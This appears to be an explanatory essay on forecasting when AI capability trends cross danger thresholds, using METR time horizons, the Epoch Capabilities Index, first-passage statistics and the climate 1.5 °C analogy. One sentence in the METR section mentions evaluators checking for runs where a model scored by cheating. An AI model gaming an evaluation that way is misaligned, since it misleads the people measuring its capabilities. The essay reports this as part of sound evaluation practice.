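# Predicting when an AI capability trend will cross a danger threshold

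## What it means to date a threshold crossing

Some safety policies for artificial intelligence (AI) call for action only once AI systems reach a set level of capability. For example, a company may promise to guard a model more closely against theft once the model can do a specified kind of harmful work. A danger threshold is the level of capability at which serious harm becomes possible or new safeguards are required, and the crossing date is the date AI first reaches it. Forecasts of that date are useful mainly because safeguards take time to build. If a safeguard takes a year to build, its builders need to know how likely AI is to cross the threshold within that year.

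A single best-guess date doesn't show how likely a crossing is before a safeguard is ready. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build, and two forecasters both see even odds of a crossing within two years. The first is fairly sure of the timing and gives the coming year a 2% chance. The second is much less sure and gives it 24%. Those are the chances that a safeguard started today will be finished too late. If the builders start six months later, the chances rise to 20% and 39%. (These figures assume that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for the first forecaster and 1 for the second.) The builders therefore need to know the probabilities of different crossing dates, especially the early ones.

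Climate scientists face the same kind of question when they predict when global warming will reach 1.5 °C above the pre-industrial level, the lower of the two limits in the Paris Agreement. Temperature is a simpler quantity than AI capability, so it is a useful example for working out what "crossing" means.

### Three meanings of "crossing"

People use the word for three different events:

- A reading comes out above the threshold for the first time. A reading is one measured value, such as one year's temperature or one model's test score, and it includes error.
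- The underlying level reaches the threshold. The underlying level is the true value of the quantity, whatever any single measurement happens to give.
- The evidence becomes strong enough for people to be confident that the underlying level has reached the threshold.

Several international organisations announced 2024 as the first calendar year with a global temperature more than 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. *A year above 1.5 °C* (Bevacqua, Schleussner and Zscheischler) gives an average of 1.55 °C across datasets. But one year's temperature includes natural swings. The 2023 reading was 1.43 °C, while the best estimate of human-caused warming that year was 1.31 °C. El Niño, a recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific, caused part of the difference.

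The Paris limit concerns human-caused warming over decades, so climate scientists commonly measure the underlying level with a 20-year average and date the crossing to the middle of that period. This delays confirmation, because an average centred on 2030 requires temperature data up to about 2040. Bevacqua and colleagues note that other ways of tracking the limit are also uncertain enough that people will establish the crossing only in hindsight.

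Tests for dangerous AI capabilities can easily detect a threshold crossing late. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) explains why with a simple model that separates an AI system's true danger level from the highest level that a set of tests detects. In the model, a system never passes a test above its true level, so the detected level is a lower bound, and it falls short wherever the tests are sparse or insensitive. The first reading above the threshold then comes some time after the crossing, a delay called the detection lag. Ordinary capability scores, by contrast, can be too high or too low, because a flawed task may let a weak system pass and a poor choice of tools may make a strong one fail.

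The builders of the safeguard care about the underlying level, because that is what makes harm possible, but they can't observe it. If they start building only after the crossing is confirmed, the safeguard will be late by the detection lag plus the year it takes to build. Starting at the first high reading shortens this delay but causes some false alarms, and the safeguard will still be late unless that reading comes a full year before the crossing. This is why it helps to forecast the crossing before any reading reaches the threshold.

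### How benchmark scores become a time series

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It yields a new score only when a developer finishes a model and someone tests it, whereas global temperature is measured every year.

The research organisation METR publishes its measurements on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which also describes how it makes them. The evaluators first connect the model to software that lets it use tools, and adjust this setup on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each task of a larger test set, about a thousand runs in all. Afterwards they look for runs in which the model scored by cheating, and human reviewers check the suspicious ones. The process takes at least one to two weeks, often with restarts when a task or the infrastructure breaks. METR also skips some models.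 In May 2026 the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measurement. Between April 2025 and May 2026 the gaps between additions to the page ranged from one to 72 days.

The resulting points do not form a rising line, since many new models are smaller or cheaper and score below the best existing one. Forecasters therefore usually follow the frontier, the best score that any model has reached up to a given date. If model $i$ appears at time $t_i$ with true capability $X_i$, and its reading contains an error $e_i$, the measured frontier is a running maximum:

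$$F(t) = \max_{i:\ t_i \le t} (X_i + e_i)$$

A running maximum, the best score so far, rises in steps and never falls. A smooth trend line may pass the threshold in March, but if the next strong model appears in June, the crossing happens in June. Lucky scores also bias the maximum upward. If five equally capable models have independent, normally distributed errors, the best of their five scores will overshoot the true value by an average of 1.16 standard deviations, and the overshoot remains until a better score replaces it. A plot of annual temperatures, by contrast, comes back down when a cooler year follows an unusually hot one.

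The crossing date also depends on the threat a safeguard is meant to stop. METR's page covers public models, but developers have these models before the public does. For theft by outsiders or misuse by staff, the crossing date is the day the developer has the model, and for misuse by customers it is the release date.

### Time horizon, saturation and the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's own scale is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR's researchers time human experts on each task, fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and find the task length at which the curve passes 50%. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The time horizon measures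 how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, since models usually finish much faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of about that length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

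Suppose a policy sets its threshold at a time horizon of eight hours. METR (2026) estimated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that this was still the longest time horizon METR had measured as of mid-January 2026. On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which Cotra puts at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

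The first reading above eight hours therefore came between mid-January and 20 February. It is much less clear when the underlying level reached eight hours. It may have done so with Opus 4.5, whose interval extends well past eight hours, with Opus 4.6 two and a half months later, or with some other model. Because both intervals begin below eight hours, nobody could be confident from these two measurements that the level had crossed the threshold at all. That would require a model whose whole interval lies above the threshold, or a series of later models that score well beyond it.

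Those intervals are wide largely because METR's suite was by then close to saturation, the point at which the best models pass a test so consistently that it no longer separates them. Cotra counts 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, evaluators need plenty of tasks that it fails, and few remained. METR (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated" in a February progress report, and warned in May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite therefore could not have dated the crossing of a 40-hour threshold. The difficulty has persisted. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

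One response is to combine many benchmarks, so that harder ones take over as easier ones saturate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, does this on a single scale of general capability. Its method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles item-response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. Here the AI models are the test-takers and whole benchmarks take the place of questions. Epoch AI gives the expected score of a model with capability $C$ on a benchmark with difficulty $D$ and slope $\alpha$ as

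$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Saturation follows from the formula. Epoch AI estimates a slope of 0.21 for the puzzle test ARC-AGI. At that slope, a model that goes from five points below the benchmark's difficulty to five points above it raises its expected score from 26% to 74%. A model that goes from 20 points above to 30 points above gains as much capability, but its expected score rises only from 98.5% to 99.8%. Noise in the scores can easily hide a difference that small.

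Unlike degrees Celsius, ECI points do not form an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same increase. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability does. This does not affect recognising a crossing, which only requires knowing whether a model is above or below the threshold, because stretching the scale changes neither the order of the models nor the date of the crossing. The choice of scale matters more for forecasting. Extending a straight line into the future assumes that progress is steady in the chart's units, and the same models can form a straight line on one scale and a curve on another.

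### Five sources of uncertainty

The simplest forecast divides the distance to the threshold by the speed of approach. If the underlying level is now $x$, the threshold is $L$, and the level rises at an average rate $\mu$ (the drift), the expected time to crossing is $(L - x)/\mu$. For a quantity that grows exponentially, as the time horizon has so far, it is easier to count doublings. Suppose, for illustration, that the frontier time horizon is 12 hours, the threshold is 96 hours, and the doubling time is six months. The horizon must double three times to reach 96 hours, so the forecast is 18 months.

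1. Random variation in progress. Models arrive at irregular intervals, and some improve on their predecessors far more than others do. Even if the three inputs were exactly right, the actual wait would scatter around 18 months.

2. Error in readings. If the 12 hours came from a single model with the interval of Claude Opus 4.6, the true starting point could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the wait anywhere from 25 months down to 3. A trend through many models narrows this range, because independent errors partly cancel. Errors that the models share do not, for example if the human times for the longest tasks are all too high.

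3. Error in the estimated rate. Forecasters infer the doubling time from a limited number of models. If it is really five months the wait is 15 months, and if it is seven the wait is 21. This error grows with distance: for a threshold six doublings away, the same two doubling times give dates a full year apart.

4. Change in the rate. Forecasters could know the past doubling time perfectly and still miss, if progress speeds up or slows down. A lasting change of this kind is a trend break, and Epoch AI has tested several AI metrics for one. Recent breaks are hard to recognise. When the estimates went from about five hours to about twelve in two and a half months, the cause could have been faster progress, one unusually large step, error in either reading, or some mixture.

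5. Doubt about where the threshold lies. A policy may describe a danger in words, such as substantial help to someone building a weapon, and leave open which benchmark score corresponds to it. If the right figure could be 48 hours or 192 hours instead of 96, the wait could be 12 months or 24. Testing more models on the same benchmark would sharpen the estimates of the frontier and its rate, but it would leave this doubt as large as before. To reduce it, someone has to find out what models with a given score can actually do outside the test.

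## The mathematics of first-passage times

If a capability rises steadily by $m$ doublings a year, it will reach a threshold $a$ doublings above its current level in $a/m$ years. Progress is uneven, so the actual wait varies around that figure. The random wait until a fluctuating quantity first reaches a set level is called the first-passage time. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (Lee and Whitmore, 2007) describes its use in medicine and engineering, where the quantity is a patient's health or a component's strength and the crossing is an illness or a breakdown.

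### A straight trend with random variation

The simplest model of uneven progress is Brownian motion with drift. Measured from today's level, the level after $t$ years is

$$X(t) = m t + s\,W(t)$$

Here $W(t)$ is standard Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose successive changes are independent and normally distributed, with variance $t$ after $t$ years. After $t$ years the level has mean $mt$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt{t}$, so the volatility $s$ is measured in doublings per square root of a year.

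The first-passage time $T$ is the earliest $t$ at which $X(t)$ reaches $a$. Its probability density is

$$f(t) = \frac{a}{s\sqrt{2\pi t^3}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a - m t)^2}{2 s^2 t}\right)$$

This is the inverse Gaussian distribution, which describes when the path first reaches a fixed level. The path's position at a fixed time follows a Gaussian, or normal, distribution. *On the streaming model for redshift-space distortions* (2017), a cosmology paper that uses the same formula, traces the inverse Gaussian to Erwin Schrödinger in 1915 and its name to the statistician Maurice Tweedie.

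The mean and variance are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{a}{m}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{a s^2}{m^3}$$

The mean crossing time, $a/m$, is the same as on the straight line. By that time, the random variation in the level has a variance of $s^2 a/m$. Dividing a distance by the speed $m$ turns it into a time, so dividing this variance by $m^2$ gives the variance of the crossing time, $as^2/m^3$.

The distribution is skewed towards late dates because random variation builds up over time. A path that crosses early has had little time to stray from the trend, while one that is still below the threshold on the expected date keeps fluctuating and can fall further behind. The most likely date therefore comes before the mean, as Giner and Smyth (2016) note in *statmod*, which describes their software for the distribution.

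In the earlier example, a 12-hour time horizon is three doublings away from a 96-hour threshold. If we now assume that the horizon doubles every four months ($m = 3$ a year) and that the volatility is 0.6, the mean wait is one year, the variance is $3 \times 0.36 / 27 = 0.04$, and the standard deviation is 0.2 years. The most likely crossing date is 11.3 months away and the median is 11.8. Ninety per cent of crossings fall between 8.5 and 16.3 months, a range that extends further after the mean than before it.

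With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of a crossing by time $t$ is

$$P(T \le t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{mt - a}{s\sqrt{t}}\right) + e^{2am/s^2}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{mt + a}{s\sqrt{t}}\right)$$

The first term is the probability that the level is above the threshold at time $t$. The second is the probability that it crossed earlier and has since fallen back. In the example, the two terms are 50% and 4% after one year, for a total of 54%.

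A frontier can't fall back as this path can, but the crossing date is the same because the running maximum of a path first reaches the threshold at the same moment as the path itself. *On competing risk and degradation processes* (Singpurwalla, 2006) uses this property to model wear in machines. In its model, the hidden damage never decreases and equals the running maximum of a visible marker, such as crack length, that can go up and down.

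### An uncertainty budget in doublings

The 0.2 years leaves out errors in the rate, the current level and the location of the threshold. Engineers who predict when a component will fail face a similar problem. *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships for reliability analysis* (2026) has separate terms for the starting condition, the rate of wear, measurement error and random variation over time.

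A first-order calculation is enough to compare their effects. It multiplies each standard error by the change in $a/m$ per unit of error. An error of one doubling in the distance moves the date by $1/m$, or a third of a year. An error of one doubling a year in the rate moves it by $a/m^2$, which is also a third of a year here. The table gives results for some illustrative standard errors, both for this threshold and for one 12 doublings away.

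| Source of uncertainty | Assumed size | Effect on the date, 3 doublings away | Effect on the date, 12 doublings away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation in progress | 0.6 doublings per root year | 0.20 years | 0.40 years |
| Rate of progress | 0.5 doublings a year | 0.17 years | 0.67 years |
| Current level | 0.5 doublings | 0.17 years | 0.17 years |
| Location of the threshold | 1 doubling | 0.33 years | 0.33 years |
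| Total | | 0.45 years | 0.86 years |

If the errors are independent, their variances add, so each total is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. For the nearer threshold, uncertainty about its location accounts for more than half of the total variance. Measuring the current level perfectly would cut the total only from 0.45 to 0.42 years, while halving the uncertainty about the threshold would cut it to 0.35. For the distant threshold, uncertainty about the rate matters most, because the effect of an error in the rate grows in proportion to the distance, while the effect of random variation grows only with the square root of the distance.

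Treating the errors in the rate and the current level as independent understates the uncertainty in the forecast date when both estimates come from one line fitted through past readings. If the latest readings are too high by chance, the line ends too high and is too steep, and both errors make the forecast date earlier. For a line through many evenly spaced readings, the correlation between the two errors is about 0.87, which raises the total uncertainty for the nearer threshold from 0.45 to 0.50 years.

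The extra uncertainty matters most for early crossings. The chance of a crossing within six months is about 0.03% with random variation alone and about 12% with all four sources of uncertainty, treated as independent and normally distributed. The 12% figure is an average of inverse Gaussian probabilities over the possible rates, levels and thresholds. Singpurwalla derives this kind of average for a component with an unknown breaking point and finds that the cumulative curve rises less steeply than it would for a single known threshold.

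None of the budget's four lines allows for a break in the trend. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* (2025) warns that a model like this gives biased results if it assumes the wrong shape for the average trend. If the rate in the example halved tomorrow, the expected wait would grow from one year to two, a shift of more than twice the budget's total standard error.

### Infinite means and Fieller's interval

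With positive drift, the expected wait is finite. Without drift, Brownian motion still reaches every level eventually, but the expected wait is infinite. *Identification for Inverse Gaussian Channels* (2026) gives the density of the wait without drift, which shrinks as $t^{-3/2}$ at late dates, too slowly for the average to be finite. Even so, with a distance of three doublings and a volatility of 0.6, half of all paths cross within 55 years. If the drift points away from the threshold, some paths never cross. With the same distance and volatility and a drift of −0.1 doublings a year, only 19% ever cross.

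In *Three-level qualitative classification of financial risks under varying conditions*, Bouthelier-Madre and Escudero (2025) use these three cases to grade credit risk, where the crossing is a company's default. Risk is high if the mean time to default is finite, medium if default is certain but the mean time is infinite, and low if the company may never default.

The mean wait can be infinite even if the forecaster thinks a stall is very unlikely. On a straight trend that starts a distance $a$ below the threshold, the wait exceeds $t$ years whenever the rate lies between zero and $a/t$. If the forecaster's probability density for the rate has a positive value $p$ at zero, the probability of such a wait is roughly $pa/t$ for large $t$. The mean wait is the integral of this probability over all $t$, which is infinite because $1/t$ shrinks too slowly.

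A normal distribution for the rate always has some density at zero, which makes the mean crossing time infinite. In the example the rate is six standard errors above zero, so this has no practical importance. It matters for forecasters who have only a few readings or think a long plateau is plausible. They can instead report quantiles, such as the dates by which the chance of a crossing reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The 10% date is nearly the same whether the slowest scenarios take 50 years or 500, but those scenarios can dominate the mean. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance that the crossing never happens, there is no 90% date, and the forecaster should report that.

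Dividing by an uncertain rate also complicates confidence intervals. The date at which a fitted line reaches a chosen value is a ratio of two estimates, an example Franz (2007) gives in *Ratios*. The usual first-order interval for such a ratio is symmetric and always finite, so it can't show that the data are compatible with no progress.

The statistician Edgar Fieller found an exact method in the mid-twentieth century. It takes each candidate wait $\tau$ and asks whether the data rule it out. If $\tau$ is right, then the distance minus $\tau$ times the rate should be zero, apart from estimation error. With estimates $\hat a$ and $\hat m$, standard errors $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_m$, and uncorrelated errors, the 95% interval contains every $\tau$ for which

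$$|\hat a - \tau \hat m| \le 1.96\,\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \tau^2 \sigma_m^2}$$

Suppose the estimated distance is three doublings with a standard error of 0.5, and the estimated rate is three doublings a year. (These intervals leave out random variation in progress and doubt about the threshold.) The result depends heavily on the standard error of the rate:

- At 0.5, Fieller's interval runs from 0.62 to 1.62 years. The first-order interval, 0.54 to 1.46, is slightly too early at both ends.
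- At 1.5, the interval runs from 0.45 to about 50 years. The rate is only just distinguishable from zero.
- At 1.6, the interval has no upper limit. The data rule out a crossing within the next 0.44 years, but they don't rule out any later date.

If the distance is also hard to distinguish from zero, the method might not rule out any date. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) explains these cases with a picture.

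The paper plots the rate on the horizontal axis and the distance on the vertical axis, so the slope of a line from the origin is a waiting time. An ellipse around the two estimates represents their error, and the two lines from the origin tangent to it give the limits of the interval for the waiting time. As the rate becomes less certain, the ellipse widens towards the vertical axis and the steeper line approaches the vertical, where the waiting time is infinite.

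Franz cites a proof that any method which always gives finite limits can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence, so an interval without an upper limit need not mean the method has failed. Franz also recalculates a published ratio whose denominator was barely distinguishable from zero. Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while the other methods all gave upper limits below 10. Franz considers the first-order method safe when the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of the denominator's value. The worked budget meets this condition because its standard error is one sixth of the denominator.

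### Why noisy readings cross early

The calculations so far estimate when the underlying level crosses the threshold. Engineers often define failure this way. *Optimal Stress Levels in Accelerated Degradation Testing for Various Degradation Models* (2019), for example, dates a failure by a component's mean path of wear, excluding measurement error. Because of that error, the first reading above the threshold tends to come before the underlying level crosses it.

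Suppose the level is half a doubling below the threshold and readings have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of half a doubling. (The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a larger error, of about 0.9 doublings.) A reading crosses the threshold if its error is more than one standard deviation upwards, which happens 16% of the time. If evaluators take five independent readings at this level, the chance that at least one crosses is $1 - 0.841^5$, or 58%.

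Frequent testing makes it more likely that a reading will cross the threshold before the level does. If the level rises by three doublings a year, with the same error in each reading, the chance of such an early crossing is 39% with ten evenly spaced readings a year and 97% with fifty. A slower trend also makes an early crossing more likely, because more readings are taken while the level is just below the threshold.

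Averaging reduces independent errors but not shared ones, such as the error from using human task times that are all too high. The table gives the chances of a false crossing for five readings taken half a doubling below the threshold.

| Errors in the five readings | At least one reading crosses | The average of the five crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58% | 1% |
| Half of the variance shared | 41% | 10% |
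| Entirely shared | 16% | 16% |

When readings share error, it is less likely that at least one will cross the threshold by mistake, but agreement between them is less informative. Two independent readings would both cross by mistake 2.5% of the time. If they share all of their error, both cross by mistake 16% of the time, and the second reading adds no evidence. Shared error does no harm if it affects the threshold equally. For example, if a policy sets the danger threshold at a reference model's score on the same tasks, overestimates of how long the tasks take humans raise both scores alike.

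Fluctuations in the quantity itself can cause a similar problem. Unlike Brownian motion, annual temperatures tend to return towards their trend. The standard model of this behaviour is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. Jiang, Macrina and Peters (2020), in *Multiple barrier-crossings of an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck diffusion in consecutive periods*, note that this process is certain to reach any fixed level eventually, even one far above its long-run average. A first crossing therefore doesn't show that the average has crossed. To model heatwaves, which forecasters often define as several consecutive days above a set temperature, they derive the probability of crossings in consecutive periods. Climate scientists can also count crossings across an ensemble of simulated trajectories.

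### Releases that jump past the threshold

Brownian motion is continuous, so it passes through every level on its way up, whereas AI capability can jump past the threshold with a single new model.

Suppose that releases arrive independently at random times and each adds the same number of doublings. The average rate is still three doublings a year, and the threshold is still three doublings away. If an average year brings three releases that each add one doubling, the third release makes the crossing. The mean wait is one year, as before, but the standard deviation is 0.58 years instead of 0.2. If an average year brings one release that adds three doublings, the standard deviation is a full year. Progress would have to come in about 25 steps a year of 0.12 doublings each to match the volatility of 0.6 in the earlier example. By comparison, the estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are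 about 1.3 doublings apart, although measurement error may account for part of the gap. The crossing date would vary less if releases came on a regular schedule.

Progress in steps can also change the mean wait. Suppose the threshold is three doublings away, each release adds two doublings, and an average of 1.5 releases arrive per year. Crossing the threshold then takes two releases, which overshoot it by one doubling. The mean wait is 16 months, compared with 12 months for a steady trend with the same average rate.

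Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. They keep the initial average growth at the equivalent of one doubling every 4.5 months. If each improvement doubles capability, the expected time to reach twice today's level is 4.5 months. If each improvement multiplies capability by ten, improvements must be rarer to keep the same average, so the expected time is 15 months, and the first improvement takes capability directly to ten times today's level.

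Large jumps in capability remove the warning that readings just below a danger threshold would give. They also make the crossing date depend less on exactly where the threshold is. A release that raises the time horizon from 40 hours to 200 crosses thresholds of 48, 96 and 192 hours on the same day. With smooth progress at three doublings a year, the 48-hour and 192-hour crossings would be eight months apart.

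### Self-accelerating progress

The models above keep the average rate constant, but if AI systems do a growing share of AI research, each improvement may bring the next one sooner. Two papers from autumn 2026 work out what this would mean for crossing dates. Both present theoretical models, not forecasts from data.

In the model of Li and colleagues, improvements arrive at random, at a rate proportional to $A^{\varepsilon}$, where $A$ is current capability. Each improvement multiplies $A$ by a fixed factor. If $\varepsilon$ is greater than zero, the expected waits between improvements shrink geometrically, so infinitely many improvements fit into a finite time. Li and colleagues call the end of this sequence the explosion time. It is a feature of the idealised equation, since physical limits would stop the growth. In a related model with a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using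 it in research, capability still grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite.

The paper's example uses $\varepsilon = 0.39$, from the central estimates of a working paper on the automation of AI research, and a starting rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. The explosion comes after 16.65 months without randomness, but once randomness is included, the result depends on the size of the improvements.

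| Each improvement multiplies capability by | Mean time to explosion | 5% to 95% range | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | almost zero |
| 1.1 | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| 10 | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

Larger steps make the explosion later on average, but they also make a very early one more likely. A planner who compared only the means would think tenfold steps were safer, even though they give the highest chance in the table of an explosion within a year.

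Relative uncertainty about the remaining time stays the same as the explosion approaches, because after each improvement the sequence of future waits is a scaled-down copy of the earlier sequence. If each improvement doubles capability, the standard deviation of the remaining time is always 37% of its mean, whether 19 months remain or two. The uncertainty in months shrinks in proportion to the time left. This calculation assumes that forecasters already know $\varepsilon$ and the step size exactly, so better estimates of them can't reduce the 37%.

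Under Brownian motion with steady drift, the relative uncertainty in the crossing time grows as the threshold gets closer. The standard deviation divided by the mean is $s/\sqrt{am}$, which rises from 20% at three doublings from the threshold to 40% at three quarters of a doubling. Relative uncertainty also grows in the accelerating model, because a danger threshold is a finite level and only a few waits remain when the trend is close to it. With steps of one doubling and $\varepsilon = 0.39$, it is 59% at three doublings from the threshold and 100% at one doubling.

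Li and colleagues also calculate when a slow response must begin. Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to build and must have a 95% chance of being ready before the explosion. With doubling-sized improvements, work must start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The illustration begins with an expected doubling time of 4.5 months, so in that scenario it would already be too late to reach 95%.

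The exponent $\varepsilon$ is itself uncertain, which makes the mean wait infinite again. If values just above zero are plausible, the chance of waiting longer than $t$ shrinks only as $1/t$, as it does for a straight trend with an uncertain rate. The paper illustrates this by applying a wide range of estimates for the strength of the feedback to the version without randomness. If an explosion happens, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten.

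Observers may also struggle to tell early on whether progress is accelerating. Li and colleagues consider an ideal observer who sees every improvement, knows the initial rate and must choose between steady progress and one specified rate of acceleration. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs nine improvements to keep the chance of error at or below 5%. These take 17.3 months on average, leaving only 1.7 months. If each improvement adds 1%, the observer needs 130, which take 6.6 months and leave about ten.

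Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a crossing on a path with no randomness. The first-crossing time of a threshold $y$ is

$$T(y) = \inf\{t \ge 0 : x(t) \ge y\}$$

which means the earliest time at which capability $x(t)$ is at least $y$. The definition has the same form as the one for Brownian motion, but here the path is a fixed curve. Once Burtsev has chosen the parameters, each threshold has exactly one date. Uncertainty appears only as differences between scenarios, and because the scenarios have no probabilities, they can't tell the builders of a safeguard how likely an early crossing is.

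Burtsev also separates the capability level from the point at which progress becomes self-amplifying. That point comes when an improvement in AI raises research productivity by more than the growing difficulty of research lowers it. AI development can pass this point before anyone notices faster progress, and progress can also be fast before that point is reached, for instance from more computing power. A threshold on a capability scale therefore doesn't mark the start of self-amplification.

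In the scenarios, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence are two illustrative levels on one scale. Without feedback from AI to research, the model reaches them after 24 and 96 years. Burtsev chose the first figure to fit surveys of experts, and the second follows from the assumed shape of the curve. With the strongest feedback considered, the model reaches them after 4.5 and 4.95 years. Feedback too weak to amplify itself brings AGI forward by less than three years but superintelligence by 22, so a forecaster who ignored it could be nearly right about AGI and still predict superintelligence about two decades too late.

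## How climate scientists date the crossing of 1.5 °C

### The 20-year average and its cost

The Paris Agreement sets a limit of 1.5 °C but gives no period over which to measure it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used a 20-year period in its 2021 Sixth Assessment Report. The report identifies the first such period with an average temperature at least 1.5 °C above that of 1850–1900. In a scenario close to current policies, this is most likely to be 2021–2040. Carbon Brief's *What the new IPCC report says about when world may pass 1.5C and 2C* and one chapter of the IPCC report both take the middle of the period, 2030, as the crossing date.

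Averaging over 20 years removes most natural swings. A strong El Niño, or its cool counterpart La Niña, can move a year's temperature by up to 0.2 °C, about a decade's worth of warming, as Hausfather (2024) points out in *What record global heat means for breaching the 1.5C warming limit*. Bevacqua and colleagues put the standard deviation of single years around the recent trend at 0.084 °C, which equals 3.2 years of warming at the trend of 0.026 °C a year. If the deviations were independent from year to year, averaging 20 of them would cut the error to 0.019 °C, or about nine months of warming. However, a 20-year average doesn't remove ocean cycles that last for decades. According to Climate Change in Australia's *Reaching Global Warming Levels*, these cycles could shift when the long-term average reaches a given level by five years or more.

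A centred 20-year average can confirm a crossing only ten years after it happens. It also assumes that warming is steady. Reschenhofer (2025) explains in *The latest monthly highs suggest that the 1.5°C Paris Agreement threshold will…* that the cooler years before the midpoint and the warmer years after it cancel out only if the trend is roughly straight. If the rate of warming jumps from 0.18 to 0.40 °C per decade at the midpoint, the 20-year average is 0.055 °C higher than the underlying level there, which is more than a year's warming even at the faster rate.

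To avoid the delay, scientists also estimate the current underlying level directly. Every year, Forster, Walsh and colleagues separate human-caused warming from natural influences. Their *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) puts human-caused warming at 1.37 °C in 2025, rising by 0.27 °C per decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4. At that rate, it would rise the remaining 0.13 °C and reach 1.5 °C in about 2030. Varying only the rate within its range gives dates from late 2028 to the start of 2032.

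The level of warming is much less certain. Forster and colleagues estimate that human-caused warming averaged 1.24 °C over 2016–2025, with a range from 1.0 to 1.5 °C. At the current rate, it would take almost 19 years to warm by 0.5 °C, the width of that range.

### Extending the measured record

The Copernicus Climate Change Service, which monitors the climate for the European Union, runs a public tool that fits a straight line to the last 30 years of monthly temperatures and extends it to 1.5 °C. Burggraaff (2025), in *Assessing global warming with the C3S Global Temperature Trend Monitor*, works through the calculation for January 1995 to January 2025. The line starts at 0.604 °C and rises by 0.00214 °C a month, so it reaches 1.5 °C after

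$$\frac{1.5 - 0.604}{0.00214} \approx 419 \text{ months}$$

which is late 2029. Burggraaff then estimates several errors in that date:

- The scatter of the monthly temperatures around the line gives a standard error of ten months.
- A different way of fitting the line, which uses the median slope between pairs of points, moves the date to April 2031.
- Datasets disagree about how much the world had already warmed before the modern satellite and weather-station records. This adds an uncertainty of about 0.06 °C to the whole line, or two to four years.

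The standard error of ten months is probably too small, because the fitting routine treats each month's deviation from the line as independent. In fact, hot months tend to follow hot months. Reschenhofer estimates the correlation between one month's deviation and the next at 0.65 to 0.75, using a different dataset and different trend lines. A correlation of 0.7 that decays exponentially with time would multiply the variance of the estimates by about $(1+0.7)/(1-0.7) = 5.7$, which would raise the standard error from ten months to about two years.

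The tool's documentation describes it as an illustration of warming, not a prediction, but its past dates are a useful record of how extrapolations change. SciDev.Net's *World on track to breach 1.5C target by 2030* (2026) gives the first and last dates in the table below. The October 2023 date comes from van Diemen's *Earth could exceed 1.5°C 'dangerous climate change' threshold by December 2034* (2023), and the next two come from Hausfather and Burggraaff.

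| Time of estimate | Projected crossing | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | March 2045 | 29 years |
| October 2023 | December 2034 | 11 years |
| April 2024 | May 2033 | 9 years |
| January 2025 | November 2029 | 5 years |
| January 2026 | by about 2030 | 4 to 5 years |

The projected wait until 1.5 °C fell by about 25 years in ten years. No margin of error based on the scatter around the 2015 trend line would have covered a change that large. The world warmed faster than the trend line implied, and the last few years were exceptionally hot.

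Some of the change probably comes from Copernicus revising the tool's baseline or method between the two estimates. The end of the fitted line rose from 1.28 °C in April 2024 to 1.37 °C in January 2025, but nine more months at roughly 0.3 °C above the line would have raised it by only about 0.05 °C.

The January 2026 estimate starts from a long-term level of about 1.4 °C and uses the average warming rate of the last 15 years instead of 30. A shorter window responds sooner to a change in the rate, but it makes the estimated rate less certain, because halving the number of evenly spaced readings nearly triples the standard error.

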